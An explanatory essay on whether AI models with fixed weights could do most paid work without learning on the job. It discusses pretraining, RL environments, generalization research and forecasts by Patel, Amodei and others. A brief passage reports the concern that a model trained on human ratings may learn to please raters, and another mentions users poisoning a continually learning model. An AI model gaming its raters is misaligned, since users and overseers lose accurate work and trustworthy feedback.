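# Could AI do most paid work without learning on the job? Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the need for continual learning

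## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text, computer code or commands to other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) train each model before releasing it to very large numbers of users, and the model usually does not change while people use it. Some researchers expect these models to take over much of the work people are now paid to do. Others doubt it, because people become good at their jobs largely by doing them, and a model that stays the same after release seems unable to learn this way.

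### How a model is made, and why it then stays fixed

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start random. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the network processes trillions of tokens (pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the correct tokens. Grammar, facts and programming all help with prediction, so the weights gradually store a good deal of each.

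The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. An RL environment is a simulated task with a way to score attempts, such as a broken program with tests that the repaired version must pass, or a copy of a website with a booking to complete. Tasks whose results a computer can check automatically are called verifiable, and they are the easiest to use in bulk. Developers rely on human ratings for qualities such as tone or helpfulness. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026 that developers began RL with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and were by then adding many other kinds of task (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

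Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did well does not change the weights. One reason for freezing them is that training a network on new material tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Another is that if every conversation altered the model, malicious users could train it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually undo its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned, Transformer reports, that safety tests done before release may no longer hold for a model that keeps learning afterwards.

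So most developers currently choose to keep weights fixed, for good reasons, but there are exceptions. The start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an openly available model to their own software and retrain it automatically on feedback from use. According to Inc. Russia, its clients include the legal-AI company Harvey. In October 2026 Google Research described a method with a scheduled "sleep" phase, when a model stops taking input and moves what it has learned during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats this as research that Google might one day ship. The argument about paid work mostly concerns the ordinary case, where what a model encounters in use can affect its weights only when the developer trains and releases a new version.

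### Three places for a lesson

Suppose an AI system that processes invoices for a wholesaler learns that one supplier always quotes prices without tax. That fact could be stored in the model's weights, as the rules of English spelling are. The system would then always have it available without a reminder.

It could also sit in the context window, the text and other input that the model can use at once. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer, and Amodei estimates that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. Material in the window can improve the model's work immediately. For example, a model that is shown a few corrected invoices will usually handle the next one the same way. This is called in-context learning. It uses the model's weights without changing them, and the improvement is lost when the session ends unless it has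 been saved elsewhere.

The remaining place is notes, which are files that an agent (a model set up to carry out tasks with software tools) writes and rereads in later sessions. A chatbot's memory feature works similarly, with software fetching details about the user from a separate database. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes keeping a few short reminders in the context window at all times, such as that the company prefers to communicate in German, and storing much longer documentation on disk for the model to search when it needs to. A note has an effect only when it returns to the context window, so someone or something must record the right lesson and look it up at the right moment. One line is enough to record the supplier's habit about tax, but it is less clear what to write down to record the ability to recognize a good photograph.

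The same essay separates having the right information from becoming more capable. It predicts that notes will provide the information, but that greater capability will come only with the next generation of models. How much this handicaps a model depends on what people learn in their first months in a job. Good notes may be enough if people mostly learn facts about the employer, but even very long notes may be a poor substitute if they mostly gain skill and judgment.

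### Continual learning and learning on the job

Continual learning, in the strict sense, means repeatedly updating a model's weights from its experience in use without losing earlier abilities. On-the-job learning means lasting improvement at a particular job from doing it, wherever the lessons are stored. A system could learn on the job without updating its weights, by keeping excellent notes. A system capable of continual learning could still be slow to learn any given job.

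Researchers do not consistently distinguish continual learning from on-the-job learning. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a classical literature in which learning meant changing a model's weights during a training stage before release. The survey widens the term to include memory, libraries of reusable skills and rules of interaction, all of which are outside the weights. The essay *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes today's continual learning as "entirely explicit", consisting of text files that software inserts into the agent's context. Under the strict definition, this is not continual learning, though it may well be on-the-job learning.

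The difference can make two forecasts look further apart than they are. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. Some months later, Amodei told him there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. But the first method Amodei mentioned was making the context longer, which doesn't change the weights. A company could do that and say it had solved continual learning, while Patel could still say it hadn't solved what he meant by the phrase.

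Some disagreement remains after the terms are clarified. Patel also asked when he would be as happy with an AI that had worked for him for six months as with a human video editor who had done the same. That question is about on-the-job learning, regardless of where the lessons are stored. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even confidence, which puts his date between 2027 and 2029, only a few years before Patel's 2032. Patel had expected the confusion over terms. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicted that laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but that human-level learning was perhaps another five to ten years off.

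### From single tasks to most jobs

"AI will automate white-collar work" can also mean several things, from narrowest to broadest. AI may do single tasks within a job. It may do most of a job's tasks, while a person does the rest. It may do the whole job, so that the employer no longer needs anyone in the post. Or it may do whole jobs in most kinds of work that employers would otherwise pay people to do, which is broad economic substitution.

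People easily conflate these steps. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that even if AI progress stalled completely, white-collar tasks should be automated within five years. Patel disagreed, estimating that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear under a complete stall. But Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about jobs, and Patel granted in the same passage that many tasks would be automated. His own example was tidying automatic transcripts. A model could do this passably, but he still paid a person because the model could not learn his preferences over time.

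The arithmetic of partial automation shows how much hangs on the last step within a job. Suppose a job takes a fixed number of hours for each unit of output, and AI does a share *s* of those hours at negligible cost in time. The worker still has to supply the remaining 1 − *s*. Output per worker can therefore rise to at most

1 / (1 − *s*)

times its former level. Computer engineers know the same rule as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. At 80% of the hours the limit is 5 times, and at 95% it is 20 times. A person is still needed in both cases.

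"Negligible cost in time" is a generous assumption, since somebody usually has to instruct the AI and check its work. If that takes a fraction *c* of each hour the AI replaces, the limit drops to 1 / (1 − *s* + *cs*). The right-hand column below uses *c* = 10%, only as an illustration.

| Share of hours done by AI | Greatest output per worker, no checking | With checking at 10% of the hours replaced |
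|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

Even light supervision soon becomes the main constraint. If checking the AI's work takes a person 10% of the time the work used to take, output per worker can't exceed 10 times its old level, however good the AI is at everything else.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the share of hours AI has taken over from the speed-up. In the same interview, Amodei said that models wrote 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, which he called a very weak criterion, and guessed that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%. AI would produce that speed-up by taking over 13 to 17% of the hours, if this took no human time. Both figures date from early 2026 and the second is a guess, but they show that AI's share of the output can be much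 larger than its share of the work.

None of this determines the number of jobs, which also depends on demand. If AI does 95% of the hours, the employer needs only one worker in twenty if customers want no more of the product than before, but needs all of them if customers want twenty times as much. If AI does 100% of the hours, the employer can expand without hiring. Whether AI gets from 95% to 100% may depend on whether it can do the part of a job that people learn on the job.

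### What exactly is being claimed

The most ambitious version, the remote-worker claim, is that models with fixed weights could do any job a skilled person can do through a computer, including the parts that take a newcomer months to learn. Amodei leans towards this view. He told Patel that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, but that he did not know for sure. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reaches a similar position with an argument based on notes.

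Patel rejects the remote-worker claim for today's models. In November 2026, Patel said that OpenAI's GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", despite its success in mathematics (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed object to the claim on more general grounds. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep revising its approximations for as long as it operates (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). If they are right, more training before release would help but could never replace learning after release.

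A more modest version, the revenue claim, is that fixed-weight models could earn trillions of dollars a year and still leave gaps. Amodei asserts this version with much more confidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thinks that models stuck at roughly their early 2026 level, with no continual learning, would still have a transformational impact. Patel was sceptical. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he expected revenues in the hundreds of billions by 2030, even assuming significant progress on continual learning. The revenue claim implies little about substitution. Patel puts the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. AI revenue of $2 trillion would equal about 4% of that, and some of that revenue would come from uses that replace nobody.

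The AI-research claim is that fixed-weight models need not be able to do most jobs if they can automate AI research, which would then supply whatever is missing, including better learning. Patel called this "super implausible" in December 2025 because he thought a system without a child's ability to learn was unlikely to discover how learning works. He has since changed his mind and now expects superintelligence by 2030 through automated AI research. His opinion of present models as employees has hardly changed, so he can consistently accept the AI-research claim and reject the remote-worker claim.

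The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagrees for a different reason. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes the prospect of self-improving AI seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He is objecting to the inference from what AI can do to what will happen to employment, and his objection would stand even if a laboratory built a model that could learn any job. Amodei accepts a weaker form of the point. He thinks the large revenues could arrive a year or two after the capability, or conceivably five, because companies have to approve, secure and reorganise around whatever they buy. Patel doubts that such delays are the main reason for slow adoption, since firms hire people all the time.

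## Training on many tasks: does broad skill follow?

The remote-worker claim requires a model to start a job already able to do nearly all of it. Training before release might achieve this in two ways. Models could generalize, so that practice on enough different tasks gives them skill at tasks that weren't included. Or developers could include almost every task that employers pay for, so that models hardly need to generalize. Researchers at Anthropic have argued for each. The two strategies look alike from outside because both lead a developer to buy many RL environments.

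### The analogy with GPT-1 and GPT-2

Amodei uses the history of pretraining to argue that broad training leads to generalization. He told Patel in February 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of literary text, which he remembered as fan fiction. Getting better at predicting that text did little to improve the model's predictions of other kinds. For GPT-2, OpenAI used a far broader sample of writing, collected from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and skill began to carry over. Amodei recalled giving the model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. It was in effect fitting a line, badly, to data it had never seen before.

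Amodei thinks RL is now at the same point. Contest mathematics was a narrow start, like fan fiction for text models, and the range of tasks has widened since then. Once it is wide enough, he expects skill to carry over as it did with text. The developer pays for the training only once, because it can copy the finished weights at almost no cost and every copy has the same skills. A pretrained model already has broader knowledge of samurai history, baseball and electronics than Amodei does, and he suspects that such breadth could make models better than people at everything.

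Amodei concedes that it is puzzling that models need trillions of tokens of training data, far more than any person reads. His explanation is that the human brain starts with structure from evolution, whereas a model's weights start random, so pretraining and RL have to do some of what evolution did as well as some of what a person learns in a lifetime. If so, poor sample efficiency during training may matter little, because the developer only has to train the model once, and an employer cares more about how quickly the finished model learns from its context window.

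The analogy is weakest on data supply. When OpenAI wanted broad text, the web already existed, written by people for other reasons. No similar store of tasks with scoring attached exists, so someone has to build them. Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments, compares this to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would have failed for lack of data even with enough computing power (quoted in Patel, 2025). GPT-2 was also a long way from professional work. By Patel's count, OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so a "GPT-2 moment" for RL would be encouraging, but we still wouldn't know how long the remaining progress would take.

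### Covering every job instead

Bricken and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL, told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025) that they think white-collar work could be automated even if models keep generalizing poorly. Douglas saw no evidence that models learn as fast as people, but he saw no limit to the complexity of what they can learn from a clean enough reward. Developers can therefore make up for slow learning with more data. Collecting data on each white-collar task is expensive, but it costs little compared with the salaries employers pay for that work. Bricken said it would be worth doing even if developers had to give the model data for every task individually.

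Mechanize is a company that plans to build simulated workplaces in which agents learn through RL. It estimates the market at about $18 trillion a year in American wages and $60 trillion worldwide. Mowshowitz quotes both the plan and the estimate in *You Better Mechanize*. Douglas and Patel are investors in the company, so each has some financial interest in the success of purpose-built environments, whatever views they express about them.

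Whether it pays to build a training environment for a task depends on how many people do that task. Suppose, for illustration, that an environment costs $1 million to build and labour costs $40 an hour. If 10,000 people each spend an hour a week on the task, automating it saves about $20 million a year and the environment pays for itself within three weeks. If only five people in one laboratory do it, the saving is about $10,000 a year and the environment takes about a century to pay for itself. Total wages can therefore be enormous even when most individual tasks are too small to justify their own environments.

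In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel answers that a person doesn't need a training pipeline to learn how this particular laboratory prepares its slides, and can then learn the next small task the same way. He thinks every job contains many such tasks, which differ between workers and even from day to day.

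His estimate is less than 25% of white-collar employment because more data would let models automate more subtasks but not build up an employee's grasp of context. The figure is a guess about the models of June 2025. Even if it is right, the upheaval could be large, since the share could be close to a quarter of all white-collar jobs.

The cost of an environment could also fall. If an AI system could build the laboratory's environment for $1,000, the environment would pay for itself in about five weeks. One reader who replied to Patel's December essay imagined AI systems running the whole process, using customers' work to identify skills the model lacks, then building an environment for each skill and retraining the model. Each skill might still take 1,000 times as much experience as a person needs, but thousands of copies could gather that experience at once. Coverage would then be harder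 to distinguish from on-the-job learning.

### How far more RL goes

Both arguments assume that more RL keeps producing better models. Amodei told Patel that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks rises log-linearly with training, so each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. Meta made a similar claim about its Muse Spark model in April 2026, and said accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. Both claims are companies' accounts of their own models, and a task outside the training set can still closely resemble one inside it.

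Independent measurements exist for smaller models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, an openly available model with about 14 billion weights, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then fitted the log-linear rule

score = starting score + *b* × ln(*C* / *C*₀)

where *C* is the computing power spent on RL, *C*₀ is the level from which the fitted line starts to rise and *b* is the rate of gain. By this rule every doubling of compute adds *b* × ln 2. Their fitted rates work out at about 4 points per doubling on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, 3 points on a test of planning, and just under 1 point on a test of programming. Practice at mathematics therefore improved programming, but at less than a quarter of the rate at which it improved contest mathematics.

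Gains cannot stay log-linear forever, because no score can exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve instead:

score = starting score + (*A* − starting score) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

Here *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. They fitted the curve to the early part of a training run and then let the run continue to 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). The final result came close to the prediction. They also found that training methods have different ceilings, so a developer that scales up a poor method may be paying to reach a low ceiling.

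Khatri and colleagues measured progress on problems of the same kind as those in training. Cheng and colleagues also tested predictions on other kinds of problems, continuing their runs to nearly twice the compute used for the original fit. The forecasts held up well for mathematics and less well for programming and planning. The average score of a second model, trained on mathematics and code together, began to level off. So a developer can forecast fairly well how more RL will affect the skill it is training. The published work gives much less help with forecasting the effect on untrained skills, which is the forecast the generalization argument depends on.

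Patel complained in December 2025 that enthusiasts for reinforcement learning (RL) were relying on the prestige of pretraining, whose trend had been almost as regular as a physical law, when RL had no well-fitted public trend. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that RL compute might have to grow a million-fold for a gain comparable to a new GPT generation. The estimate is rough because Ord based it on a few of OpenAI's published charts. Khatri and colleagues had by then published a good fit for individual training runs, which answers part of the complaint. But there was still no public trend from one generation of models to the next, measured on skills that matter outside the training set.

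How well RL works also depends on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the better a model had become at predicting text in pretraining, the higher it scored after a given amount of RL. Some of their models had only 20 million weights, so the exact relationship may not hold for commercial models. If it holds roughly, RL will be least effective for work that rarely appears in the pretraining data.

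### Does practice at mathematics help with anything else?

Cheng and colleagues designed their experiment partly to answer this. They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, on the same mathematics problems, and trained a second version of Qwen on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They tested every model on 18 benchmarks before and after training. The table shows the percentage scores on six of these benchmarks.

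| Benchmark | Qwen before RL | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma before RL | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
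| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen's results partly support Amodei. Training on mathematics alone raised its scores in programming, science and planning, and adding a small amount of code raised them further, along with its scores in mathematics. But both versions got worse at using tools and following instructions, the skills in the table closest to office work. Gemma, trained on the same problems, got better at using tools and worse at planning. Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, the mathematics-trained Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four.

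Some of this contrast probably comes from the models' starting points. The Gemma model had already been trained as an assistant and the Qwen model had not, so Qwen had more to gain from basics such as answering in the expected form. Qwen's score on CoQA, a reading test, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%, which looks more like a change in how it answers than an improvement in reading.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simple mathematical model. When a language model starts on a problem it picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra, and then carries it out. RL on mathematics raises the probability of strategies that earn reward on mathematics, and the change spills over to any problem that looks similar to the network. Let *S* be the set of strategies that training rewarded most on similar problems, and *M* the set that would actually work on the new one. If training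 continues for long enough, the probability of choosing a strategy that works approaches

*p*₀(*S* and *M*) / *p*₀(*S*)

where *p*₀ is the probability the model gave to those strategies before RL. Suppose that it used to recall a fact 50% of the time, search 30% of the time and try algebra 20% of the time, and that training rewarded search and algebra equally. On a new problem that only algebra solves, its chance of choosing correctly rises from 20% to 20/50, or 40%. On a problem that only recall solves, the chance falls from 50% to zero.

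On this account, training on a wider range of tasks helps because more strategies earn reward on at least one task, so the model keeps them. This fits Amodei's argument well, but the formula also implies that the training tasks must reward the strategies a job requires. Adding a hundred kinds of puzzle might not improve performance on a task that requires asking a colleague. The derivation also assumes that the set of strategies is fixed and that training problems do not interfere with one another, and either assumption may be false in real training.

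Imitation transferred even less reliably. Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen to copy 40,000 worked solutions written by a larger model. This raised its AIME 2024 score to 63.0%, higher than that of either RL version, but its programming score fell to 18.8% and its tool-use score to 4.1%. A developer who used expert demonstrations to teach a model many skills would have to keep checking that each new skill had not damaged the old ones.

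*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares kinds of training task by computing lower bounds on a trained model's accuracy instead of measuring accuracy directly. Training on mathematics raised the bound in every other area, but training on other areas either made no difference to the bound for mathematics or lowered it. SQL, a language for querying databases, was the most isolated area. It is a standard office skill, so this result suggests that developers may have to train some office skills directly.

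*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) studies open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. Small models improved on these tasks when a reward model, a second network trained to score answers, supplied the reward, and the gains grew as the training prompts became more open-ended. When an automatic checker supplied the reward instead, the gains levelled off regardless of the prompts. Training on chat prompts with a reward model also improved performance on mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. The experiments covered single answers without extended reasoning, so they provide little evidence about long projects.

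Amodei admits some doubt about only one thing: whether models will become good at tasks nobody can verify automatically, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He is almost certain they will, because he already sees substantial generalization to these tasks from verifiable ones. Developers can also reward open-ended work with ratings or reward models, as they already do for tone. But Douglas warned that people are poor judges of which answer is better and tend, for example, to prefer the longer one. A model trained on such ratings may learn to please the rater.

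### New abilities or steadier ones

RL could raise scores by teaching a model something new, or by making it do more often what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to separate these by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If *p* is its chance of success on one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Pass@*N* is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in *N* attempts, averaged over a benchmark. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will almost always fail on a single try, but has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries.

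Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics. With one attempt per problem, it solved 33% of AIME 2024 problems, against 16% for the original model. With 1,024 attempts, the original did better, at 90% against 83%. Yue and colleagues had reported the same reversal in 2025, and some readers concluded that RL only narrows a model to answers it could already produce. On other benchmarks, however, the trained model did better even with 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, mathematics training raised the score from 4% to 10% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding code to the training raised the 1,024-attempt score to 67%.

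These comparisons are less precise than they look. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gap between 90% and 83% is two problems, and the trained model was ahead by two problems on the 2025 contest. A gain on BoxNet also doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy, since the model could already have had a strategy that was too rare to appear in 1,024 attempts, and RL made it appear regularly.

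Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify the strategies used by a model before and after RL, with 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original's 16 answers to that question. On one programming problem, all of the original's answers compared pairs of items directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, a much faster method. But 16 answers are too few to show that the original model lacked a strategy. A strategy it used 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

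When Patel raised the 2025 result, Douglas replied that the researchers had probably used very little RL compared with the pretraining behind their models. He said compute is a decent proxy for how much new ability training adds. DeepMind's programs had learned to play Go and chess beyond human level from reward alone, so he saw nothing in the method that would stop a language model from doing the same. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a prominent early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The experiments of Cheng and colleagues are also small, with 200 training steps for most results, so they can't show what a run hundreds of times longer would do.

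The distinction matters less for paid work than for theory. An employer needs an invoice processed correctly the first time, so a model that gets it right once in a thousand attempts is of no use. Bricken made the related point that, because real tasks allow so many actions, a large part of making a model reliable is getting it to concentrate on the sensible ones. RL could therefore create a great deal of economic value without adding new abilities. It would help less with the parts of a job where the original model never succeeds.

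### Computer use: easy to check, hard to practise

Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. AI has progressed more slowly at it than at code and mathematics, even though it should suit RL, because a program can often check whether the agent ordered the right item or filed the right form. In June 2026, Patel suggested in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this is because a task must be replayable as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run the same situation thousands of times, in parallel and from an identical starting point.

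This is because the algorithm learns by comparing a model's attempts at the same problem. In the method Cheng and colleagues used, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. Each training step covered 512 problems, so 200 steps required about 1.6 million attempts. If a model succeeds only 1% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 will contain no success, and with a simple pass-or-fail reward it learns nothing from them. Douglas stressed that a model must sometimes succeed before RL can help, and that language models usually do because of what they learned in pretraining.

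For code, a developer can put a repository into a container (a sealed copy of a software system) and give each of a thousand agents its own copy. But Amazon will detect and block agents that practise the same purchase on its website a thousand times over, so developers build imitations of Slack, Gmail and other common applications, which takes a lot of work. Patel also attributes slow progress to the scarcity of recordings of people using software in pretraining data, and to the size of video, which takes up about a million tokens an hour. In his 2025 essay he added that an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job right.

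Progress on benchmarks has nonetheless been considerable. Speaking from memory, Amodei said that Anthropic's model scored perhaps 15% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, when the company first released computer use, and 65 to 70% a year and a quarter later. He also said that computer use still had to become more reliable and that this was one of the things holding back deployment.

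The meaning of such scores depends on whether the benchmark gives credit for parts of a task or only for finished tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right 95% of the time, with errors independent across steps. It would score 95% with partial credit but complete only 36% of tasks without an error. If Amodei's figure counts only finished tasks, the model still failed about one in three. An employer might accept that failure rate from a supervised tool, but not from a replacement for a worker.

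Forecasts for whole assignments differ more than the scores do. In 2025 Douglas and Bricken expected that by the end of 2026 an agent could do a user's taxes on request, searching through email and orders, chasing missing invoices, asking about doubtful expenses and submitting the form. Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2028 an agent could do this for a small business as well as a competent manager could in a week. Douglas called the slow progress a temporary lapse. Patel has moved somewhat towards this view, and now thinks computer use will improve a great deal once models can write faithful copies of complex applications for themselves.

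Patel's larger point is about work that nobody can reproduce in a data centre. Building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign takes months or years, depends on how other people react, and happens once. A developer cannot rerun a campaign a thousand times, changing one speech, to find out which speech worked. The reader who imagined AI systems managing their own training also conceded that nobody can deploy 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. For such work, a model has to learn a lot from little experience or transfer what it learned from tasks that are easier to practise.

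### What the environments reveal

Several critics take the number of purpose-built environments as evidence that AI models lack something basic. Patel told Amodei that one way to paraphrase Sutton's position is that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and special environments to learn Excel or a web browser. He was not sure that Sutton would accept this paraphrase. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the problem is generalization. He told Patel in an interview published in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

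The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes in his December essay, notes that developers spend billions paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and examples of reasoning aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. He sees the need for so much effort as a sign that models still lack the critical core of learning, though he says it lengthened his timelines only slightly.

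Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, it is pointless to train them on spreadsheets and browsers beforehand, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. In his view, the laboratories' heavy spending on training environments shows that they privately expect models not to learn on the job soon. He added that the spending could not all be preparation for automating research, because an automated AI researcher would not need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint slides.

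Patel accepts that, for common tools, teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it again for every customer, but he says this argument leaves out skills specific to one company. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who responded to Patel's 2025 essay, puts more weight on economics. He expects developers to make up for poor sample efficiency with many environments and far more data than any person sees, because one training run serves every copy. On that view, a developer with a slow-learning model and a very large market would spend heavily on environments.

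Amodei rejects the premise. Speaking only for Anthropic, he told Patel that the aim was never to teach the model every skill, just as pretraining never tried to show it every possible combination of words. The environments are meant to help the model generalize, which would include learning to use an unfamiliar tool within a session. If that is right, the dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that training on many tools teaches a model to learn new ones quickly. Bricken made a similar point about people, who would struggle the first time they used Photoshop and would probably look for a demonstration.

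Patel now considers this an open empirical question. He accepts that RL has produced agents that can work out how to approach an unfamiliar problem and try something else when they get stuck. But he suspects these abilities won't extend from simulated office tasks to building a company, partly because Amodei told him that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones.

A developer's purchases cannot settle the issue, because the same Excel environment could be used to teach a model Excel or to teach it how to learn software in general. A better test would leave a class of software out of training and then measure how quickly a model became competent at it. Cheng and colleagues come closest to this with their results on tool use. After the same mathematics training, one model scored nine points higher on tool use and the other scored eight points lower. These were small models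 trained on one or two subjects. Frontier models train on vastly more, and their developers have published far less about how well they do on kinds of work left out of training.

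## A video editor after six months: what is learned on the job

However well its training generalizes, a model starts at a new employer without knowing that employer's customers, habits or tastes. A new human employee doesn't know them either, but learns them over the following months. Patel bases his case for continual learning on the video editors he employs for his podcast.

### Patel's argument

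By June 2025, Patel estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his programme. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, he described asking models to make automatic transcripts readable, find passages worth posting as clips and help him write essays. These tasks should suit a language model because they are short, self-contained and text-only. He rated the results five out of ten. The larger problem was that the models did not improve. He could keep rewriting the instructions, but he could not tell a model in general terms what was wrong and expect better work the following week.

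Patel's human editors did get better. They noticed small things, thought hard about what he and the audience responded to, and found quicker ways of working. Patel concludes that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence.

His argument has four premises. Jobs depend on many small local judgments. Nobody writes most of these judgments down. Feedback is sparse, and usually comes as a remark or a reaction that no program can score. Instructions cannot replace practice. If all four are true, neither broad training nor a good briefing will produce a satisfactory editor, so the employer needs a worker who learns on the job.

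The biologist's laboratory slides illustrate the first premise and also how much people can learn from a little feedback. If a colleague told a newcomer that this laboratory's stain leaves dark specks, the newcomer would discount such specks on every later slide.

To support the last premise, Patel imagines teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child tries to play, and when she makes her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next child reads the notes, attempts a Charlie Parker piece and fails, so the teacher improves the notes for the child after that. No child will learn to play by reading the notes, however good they become. Patel says this is the only way users can teach a model, because each new session starts with the same model and whatever text the user supplies.

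The saxophone analogy is less convincing if the model is already skilled. A beginner lacks the basic skill, whereas a model may have practised related tasks millions of times in training. It may be more like a professional saxophonist joining a new band, who has to learn the band's arrangements and what its leader likes. Written notes would help her a good deal. So the analogy works better for skills that training has failed to provide than for information specific to one workplace.

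Mowshowitz doubts the premise even for the saxophone. A teacher of AI can give the pupil millions of words of instructions, build tools for it, and return it to the same mental state for as many attempts as necessary. He is confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. But he would do the practising himself, by listening to the robot and correcting the program. His example shows that software can perform a skill once somebody has worked out how. Patel complains that nobody will work this out for every small task in every workplace.

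### Can training cover the world in advance?

Sutton and Javed's big-world argument says that the world is too complex for any agent to learn in advance, which is a more general reason to expect training before release to leave gaps. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this complexity is obvious because the world contains many other agents. An agent can adjust to the part of the world it is in, but it only finds out which part that is when it gets there.

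Sutton thinks more artificial training data would not solve this, because any simulation is tiny compared with the world it imitates. In an example close to the editor's problem, he says that what matters to him in a conversation is what the other person is thinking, which no simulator can supply. Javed adds that someone has to decide which artificial data are good. A developer training a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it.

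The interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, with some further training for real roads. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and had presumably kept finding and correcting differences from real driving, so the engineers had done the learning from experience.

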